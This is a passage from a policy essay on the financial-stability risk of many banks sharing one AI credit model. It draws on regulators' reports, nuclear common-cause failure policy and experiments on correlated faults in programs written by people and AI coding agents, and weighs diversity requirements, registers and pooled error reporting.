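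The Financial Stability Board has a set of 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, to which the Bank of England contributed. They cover subjects such as model governance, testing and incident management. The Board cannot bind firms, so the practices have legal force only where national authorities adopt them.

None of the four bodies appears to have produced a binding rule or a stress test aimed at correlated decisions.

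| Body | What it has produced on similar models or decisions |
|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Warnings and a call for better data |
| European Systemic Risk Board | A report by its scientific advisers, with policy options |
| Financial Policy Committee | Warnings, and requests for monitoring and further work by the Bank and the FCA |
| Financial Stability Board | Warnings, a survey of national authorities and 12 general practices |

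### The Treasury Committee's report

The most specific request for a stress test has come from the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee, which opened an inquiry in February 2025 and published its report on 20 January 2026 (UK Parliament, *AI in financial services*, 2025). The committee found three sources of risk to financial stability: cyberattacks, reliance on a small number of US technology firms, and herding by AI-driven trading (HFW, *AI in financial services*). It accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach and recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests, though it can't order them to do so.

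The Bank rejected the criticism but agreed that such tests are valuable. Breeden's letter describes several pieces of work:

- The Bank is analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and the main financial markets.
- It is working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests of financial firms.
- It is working with authorities abroad on simulations of AI agents that trade, to learn when they herd and whether different objectives would reduce it.

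The simulations come closest to addressing correlated error. In one of them, Project Logos, AI agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The Bank runs it with the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The Bank can vary the models in such a simulation and see whether the agents sell at the same time. But the results will be of little use for understanding lending, because herding traders affect prices within minutes, while misjudged loans cause losses over years. None of the work in the letter clearly covers a fault shared by many banks' credit models.

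In its reply, the Treasury agreed that AI offers significant opportunities if firms adopt it safely, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Meg Hillier, who chairs the Committee, said that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but criticised the Treasury's "apparent inertia", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). She was referring to the Treasury's delay in designating critical suppliers, which it began to do three months later.

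### A stress test of the lending case

In an ordinary stress test, supervisors describe a severe recession, banks estimate their losses in it, and supervisors check whether the banks would have enough capital left. To test the lending case, supervisors would keep the recession and also assume that one model has underestimated defaults at every bank that uses it.

Suppose 100 banks each have €1 billion of capital and have lent €500 million to companies with a single large customer. The model predicts that 4% of these loans will default in the recession, but 12% actually do, and a bank loses half of each loan that defaults.

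Predicted loss per bank: €500 million × 0.04 × 0.5 = €10 million

True loss per bank: €500 million × 0.12 × 0.5 = €30 million

The extra loss is €20 million per bank, or 2% of its capital, and €2 billion in total. Most banks could absorb that. But if the model misjudges small companies in general, and each bank has lent them €10 billion, the extra loss is €400 million per bank, or 40% of its capital. Many banks would then have to cut lending at the same time. The damage from this type of fault therefore depends on how many loans it affects.

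A conventional stress test could miss all of the extra loss. If the banks use the faulty scores to project their losses, each will report €10 million instead of €30 million, and the supervisors' total for the 100 banks will be too low. Supervisors may also be reassured because the banks' estimates agree. They would need an independent estimate of default rates, based on actual outcomes rather than the model's scores.

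They would also need to know a good deal about how each bank uses the model.

| What supervisors would need to know | What they can learn now |
|---|---|
| Which model and version each bank uses for lending, including through vendors | Banks' model inventories and contract registers give part of the answer, but may omit the model behind a vendor's product |
| The value and type of loans it has scored | The euro area's AnaCredit database lists most loans to companies, but not the model behind each decision |
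| How often staff overrule the model | Individual banks may keep records |
| Which borrowers it misjudges, and by how much | Usually nothing until loans default |
| Whether banks use the same scores in their stress-test projections | Supervisors can ask each bank |

Surveys of AI use, such as the one that the Bank of England and the FCA run every two years, don't fill these gaps.

Supervisors could nonetheless run a useful stress test with only the first two kinds of information. They could assume that a widely used model has underestimated defaults by half on every loan it has scored, since a stress test doesn't have to predict what will happen. The result would show which models could do serious damage if they were wrong. Supervisors can't run even this simple test without knowing which banks share a model.

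### Whether banks' decisions stay apart

Sceptics can argue that this danger is mostly hypothetical because banks rarely let such models make important decisions, and the Financial Policy Committee's findings support this view. In March 2026, the Committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as approving loans or underwriting insurance. A main reason was that firms considered the models too unpredictable and hard to interpret. In November, the Committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited.

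The ECB paper reports growing use of AI in credit scoring, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the Committee, which was writing about advanced systems such as complex deep learning, generative AI and agents. Credit scoring with simpler machine learning is already common. Simpler models can also share errors, particularly if banks buy them from the same vendor.

Human review is another possible safeguard. Business Quarter reports that 80% of the firms that answered the full set of questions in the latest UK survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, while only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. But 46% also used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% used some with conditional autonomy.

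A loan officer will probably notice if a model recommends lending to a company that closed last year. It is much harder to notice that a model has put a borrower's chance of default at 2% when it is really 4%, because the two kinds of borrower look much alike and about 96 out of 100 loans at the higher risk will be repaid anyway. Review works best against mistakes that are obvious in a single loan file, which are also the mistakes banks are most likely to find in testing.

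Varied data may offer better protection. Banks serve different customers, give the model different instructions and combine its scores with their own records, whereas the models in the laboratory studies that found high correlations answered identical questions. Real banks' errors are therefore probably less correlated, though no one appears to have published a direct comparison of decisions by banks that share a model.

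The variance formula for 100 banks shows how much variety would be necessary. Suppose part of each bank's error comes from the shared model and part from its own data and methods, and the two parts are unrelated. The correlation between two banks' errors is then:

r = shared variance ÷ (shared variance + own variance)

If a bank's own errors have three times the variance of the shared error, r is 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25. The inflation factor is then 1 + 99 × 0.25, so the variance of the banks' combined error is still about 26 times what it would be if their errors were independent. For the factor to fall to two, a bank's own errors would need 98 times the variance of the shared error.

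Such variety also doesn't remove the shared error. It only adds other errors, which tend to cancel out across 100 banks. A bank's data protect it if they correct the model, for instance by showing that companies with one large customer often fail. Some banks will have such data, and others will lend little to these companies, so the sceptics are right that the losses would be uneven.

When firms use the same AI model for different purposes, a narrow fault is less likely to harm them all at once. For example, a model that misjudges small companies' credit won't necessarily miss fraudulent payments. Different uses offer less protection when the model misjudges something that matters to many kinds of business, such as the prospects of an industry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and investment funds with different aims relied on the same few agencies' ratings of mortgage securities,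 and many of them lost money together when the ratings proved far too high.

The sceptics' strongest evidence is that banks make little use of advanced AI in core lending, but that may change. The Financial Policy Committee thinks adoption could accelerate significantly as the technology improves and firms reconsider its costs and benefits.

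## Requiring diversity or cross-firm monitoring

If banks start to entrust core lending to a few shared models, regulators could require them to use different models or monitor the same model across many banks. No AI rule in force in the EU or UK clearly requires either. US nuclear regulators have dealt for decades with a similar problem, the risk that all of a plant's safety systems run the same faulty software.

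### Shared software faults in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has several copies of the system that shuts down its reactor, so if one breaks, another can take over. But if all the copies run the same software, one programming mistake can disable them all. US design criteria dating from 1971 require designers to use diversity, such as different components or operating principles, "to the extent practical" to keep the plant from losing its protection.

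The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made this more specific for digital systems in 1993. Under the policy, which the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* sets out, an applicant had to:

1. assess whether the design had enough diversity and enough separate layers of defence;
2. analyse each possible common failure together with each accident in the plant's safety report, using realistic assumptions;
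3. provide a diverse backup wherever a common failure could disable a safety function, and document why the backup was unlikely to fail in the same way;
4. install independent displays and controls, so that operators could start critical safety functions by hand.

According to the National Academies, existing plants did not need the independent displays and controls.

The policy required applicants to assume a fault existed and work out how the plant would respond. A bank under a similar rule would have to work out what would happen if its credit model were wrong about a whole class of borrowers, even if its validators had found no problems.

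NRC reviewers now follow the agency's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which covers systems that act wrongly as well as systems that stop. It warns that if the emergency cooling system starts only partially but a false signal indicates success, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if the system had not started at all. The lending case is similarly dangerous because the model keeps returning plausible scores.

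An applicant can rule out a common fault by testing, but only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A device with ten on-off inputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, before counting sequences. A language model that reads loan applications has far too many possible inputs to test this way.

An applicant can also rule out a common fault by building diversity into the system. The diverse parts must not share power supplies, memory or maintenance tools whose failure could disable them together. Two language models trained on much the same web pages probably would not meet that standard. NRC research on diversity distinguishes between different technologies, different approaches within one technology, and different architectures within one technology. A traditional scorecard based on a bank's own loan records differs from a language model in more of these ways than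 a second language model does.

How detailed the assessment must be depends on what a failure could do. The system that shuts down the reactor always needs a detailed assessment. The cooling unit for the control room needs a less rigorous one, because staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut down the plant. A financial regulator could likewise require a more detailed assessment for a model that approves loans than for one that drafts emails.

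### How the NRC relaxed its policy

By 2022, NRC staff thought the requirement for a diverse backup was too rigid. Dorman (2022), then the agency's executive director for operations, argued in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that digital design and risk analysis had matured enough to allow exceptions even for the most important safety systems. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, went further, arguing in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* that the concerns behind the 1993 policy no longer applied. The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) called the staff's plan "a reasonable approach".

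The Commission approved the plan with some changes in May 2023. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, an applicant no longer needs a diverse backup if it shows that the failure would add little risk or that other measures deal with it adequately. The Commission also let applicants propose an alternative to the manual controls, as long as the plant is equally safe. Its staff had thought it impractical to relax that requirement.

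The burden of proof is still on the applicant. Dorman acknowledged that the industry had too little experience to estimate the probability of common software failures with confidence, so for the most important systems, staff would not accept a claim that good design had made such a failure improbable. An applicant could instead assume a pessimistic probability and show that the added risk to the plant was still tolerable. Financial regulators could take the same approach, since nobody yet knows how likely a serious fault in a shared credit model is.

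In December 2025, the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed an explicit regulatory duty to address common-cause failures in safety systems, while keeping the flexibility of the 2023 policy. The NRC does not appear to have adopted a final version. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a much broader overhaul of reactor licensing. It would let applicants depart from the general design criteria, including the one on diversity, by justifying the departure in the application instead of seeking an exemption. In its advisory letter *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), ACRS supports the overhaul but warns that removing detailed requirements could create new safety weaknesses.

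### Programs that failed together

A backup from a different team can still have the same fault. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. The researchers gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project.

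Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right output in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

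In one shared mistake, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. About half of all the faults occurred in at least two programs, and the shared faults found in the early analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. They used one small task and mostly inexperienced programmers, and did not conclude that having several versions is useless.

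In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents built on 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the entry tests. At least two of these 48 failed on the same case 429 times in a million, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake, even when different agents had written them in different programming languages.

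Combining programs still helped. When three programs voted on each output, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. The trios that failed averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed most of the individual mistakes, including those of one very poor program, but it could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

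Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern in programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. A diversity rule should therefore require evidence that two systems fail on different cases, not just that they have different names or suppliers.

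### Measures that could apply to AI

The nuclear approach does not transfer directly to banks, because a plant's operator knows the plant's whole design but no bank can see what the other 99 are doing. Developers and supervisors would therefore have to do some of the work. Officials and researchers have suggested versions of several possible measures, though often for other purposes.

Developers could release updates in stages, which the Code of Practice lists as a possible safeguard. Since bad loans take a year or two to appear, the first banks to receive an update would have to compare its decisions with the old version's. Suppose five banks each assess 50 applications a week from companies with a single large customer, and an update raises the approval rate from 50% to 60%. Each bank expects 25 approvals and gets 30, which could easily be chance. If the banks combine their results, they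 expect 125 approvals and get 150, and chance rarely adds more than 16. This comparison would catch sudden changes but not a fault present from the start, and someone would still have to judge whether the change was a mistake. The UK's rules on how critical third parties test changes could include staging, but they cover only four cloud companies. The AI Act could require staging only where a lending error counts as a systemic risk.

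Pooled error reports would be better at catching slow errors. The European Supervisory Authorities plan to combine incident reports with contract registers, but this works only once someone has noticed an incident. It would be more useful for each bank to routinely report how many loans each version of a model scored, how many defaults it predicted for each type of borrower, and how many occurred. A central bank could add up the figures without showing any bank its competitors' data. In the euro area, the ECB could add the model's name and version to its AnaCredit database of company loans. For health or voting advice, the AI Office could collect the reports, but the AI Act would need a rule for adding up harms that are individually too small to report.

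Supervisors could also test the same model at many firms. They might send 100 banks the same 1,000 old loan files with known outcomes, and ask each bank to score them with its usual model, instructions and data. The results would show which mistakes the banks share and how far their own data correct the model. The UK Treasury Committee has requested related stress tests, but those estimate losses from a fault instead of looking for one. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, supervisors already compare banks' internal models on common portfolios, though only models used to calculate capital. Extending the exercise to loan approvals would be a fairly small step. Supervisors would have to keep the files secret and replace them often, or developers might end up training on them.

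A register of which model supports which decision would show supervisors where a fault could do the most damage and whom to warn, though it would not detect errors. The ECB has called for better data on AI use and advises firms to map their suppliers, while Röttger and colleagues propose monthly reports of user numbers. For lending, each entry would need the developer, the model version, the type of decision, the yearly value of the loans and the fallback. Banks would supply the entries and their supervisors would combine them. DORA's contract register is the obvious starting point, but the new entries would have to cover models as well as contracts, or the register would still miss open-weight models that banks run themselves.

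A limit on one model's share of a market would directly reduce the chance that all firms make the same mistake at once. None of the central banks or stability bodies that have warned about shared models appears to have proposed one. Banking rules limit how much a bank can lend to a single borrower, but no EU or UK law clearly gives a regulator the power to cap a model's share of lending decisions. Such a cap would also be hard to administer. If half of all banks use one model and the limit is 40%, a regulator has to decide which banks must stop using it. Those banks might switch to a model trained on the first one's outputs, which would satisfy the cap without reducing the risk much.

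The measure closest to the 1993 nuclear policy would require each bank to keep a second way of assessing loans and document why it was unlikely to share the model's faults. The ECB already recommends fallbacks, but to catch wrong answers, banks would have to run the second method regularly on a sample of applications and investigate disagreements. Supervisors would check the banks' work. DORA's requirement for exit plans could provide a basis, because the plans must cover deteriorating quality, but lawmakers would probably have to add a duty to compare the two systems' errors.

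### One model or three

Suppose one model serves everyone and has a 2% chance of a serious fault in any year. If a regulator instead divided users equally among three models, each with a 4% chance, the expected share of users affected each year would double from 2% to 4%.

The chance that most users are hit falls, however, because at least two models must now fail in the same year. If their faults are independent, that chance is:

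3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³ ≈ 0.0047, or about 0.5%

Now suppose that 1.5 points of each model's 4% come from a cause common to all three, such as a mistake in shared training data. To keep the total at 4%, each model must have a 2.54% chance of a fault of its own. The chance that at least two models have faults of their own in the same year is about 0.19%, so the chance that most users are hit is:

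0.015 + 0.985 × 0.0019 ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7%

| Share of users hit in a year | One model | Three independent models | Three models with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 88.5% | 91.2% |
| One third | – | 11.1% | 7.1% |
| Two thirds | – | 0.46% | 0.19% |
| All | 2% | 0.006% | 1.5% |

If faults are independent, diversity cuts about 1.5 percentage points from the chance that most users are hit. The common cause reduces this benefit to 0.3 points, and if it accounts for 1.9 of the 4 points, the benefit disappears. A regulator should not assume independence, given how much language models' mistakes overlap in laboratory tests.

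Whether three models are better than one also depends on how fast harm grows with the number of users hit. If harm grows in proportion, one model is better, because its yearly chance of a fault is 2%, compared with 4% for each of the three. But suppose a fault that hits everyone is nine times as harmful as one that hits a third of users, because banks all cut lending together and rejected borrowers have nowhere else to go. If a fault that hits everyone causes 100 units of harm, the expected yearly harm is 2.0 units with one model and 1.4 with three independent ones. With the common cause, the expected harm from three models rises to 2.4 units, more than with one model.

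Banks could also run all three models on every application and follow the majority. If the faults are independent, the chance that a serious fault makes the majority wrong is at most 0.5%, which is better than the single model on both measures. With the common cause, the chance is at most 1.7%, still slightly better than 2%, but every bank has to pay for three models.

### Objections and replies

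The most obvious objection to requiring diversity is that it makes some users switch to worse models. Banks presumably chose the popular model because they thought it was better, so moving them to its rivals could cause more mistakes in total. The example assumes more harm than necessary, though, because it makes all three models worse than the original. If a third of users keep the original, with its 2% chance of a fault, and the rest are split evenly between two rivals with a 4% chance each, the expected share of users hit is 3.3%. If the faults are independent, the chance that most users are hit is only 0.3%. Registers, pooled reports and common tests avoid the problem because every bank can keep the model it prefers.

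Cost is a better argument against requiring an alternative everywhere. Suppose a second model, including staff to test it, costs each of 100 banks €2 million a year, or €200 million in total. If a shared fault would cost the banks €2 billion and has a 2% chance of occurring each year, the expected loss is €40 million a year, so even a perfect backup isn't worth the money. If the model misjudges small companies in general and the loss would be €40 billion, the expected loss at the same 2% is €800 million a year, and a backup that prevents a quarter of it pays for itself. Nogueira and colleagues point out that AI has made it much cheaper to produce several versions of a program, but banks would still have to validate each one. It makes sense to follow the NRC and require the most work where a failure would do the most harm.

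Sceptics can also argue that real diversity isn't available, because developers train their models on much the same text. This is a serious problem for rules that only require different suppliers. The coding experiments suggest that using different models still provides part of the benefit, but systems trained on other kinds of data are a better option for banks. A scorecard based on a bank's own loan records may catch a mistake that every language model makes, even if it is less accurate overall. It does not help when the scorecard and the language models share a fault, such as a lack of data from recessions.

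Another advantage of a single model is that one correction reaches everyone. If 100 banks use it and the developer finds a fault on Monday, all of them could have the corrected version on Tuesday. If three models share a fault, three developers have to find and fix it. Staged updates would also delay the correction for the last banks to receive it. A regulator could reduce this delay by exempting urgent corrections from staging, but a hurried correction can introduce a new fault everywhere at once.

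Fast correction helps most when people discover errors quickly, as they would if an assistant gave the wrong closing time for polling stations. It helps much less in the lending case, where banks may make bad loans for a year or two before anyone finds the fault. Using different models could shorten that delay. If two models rate a group of companies as risky and a third rates them as safe, a supervisor has a reason to investigate before any of the companies default.
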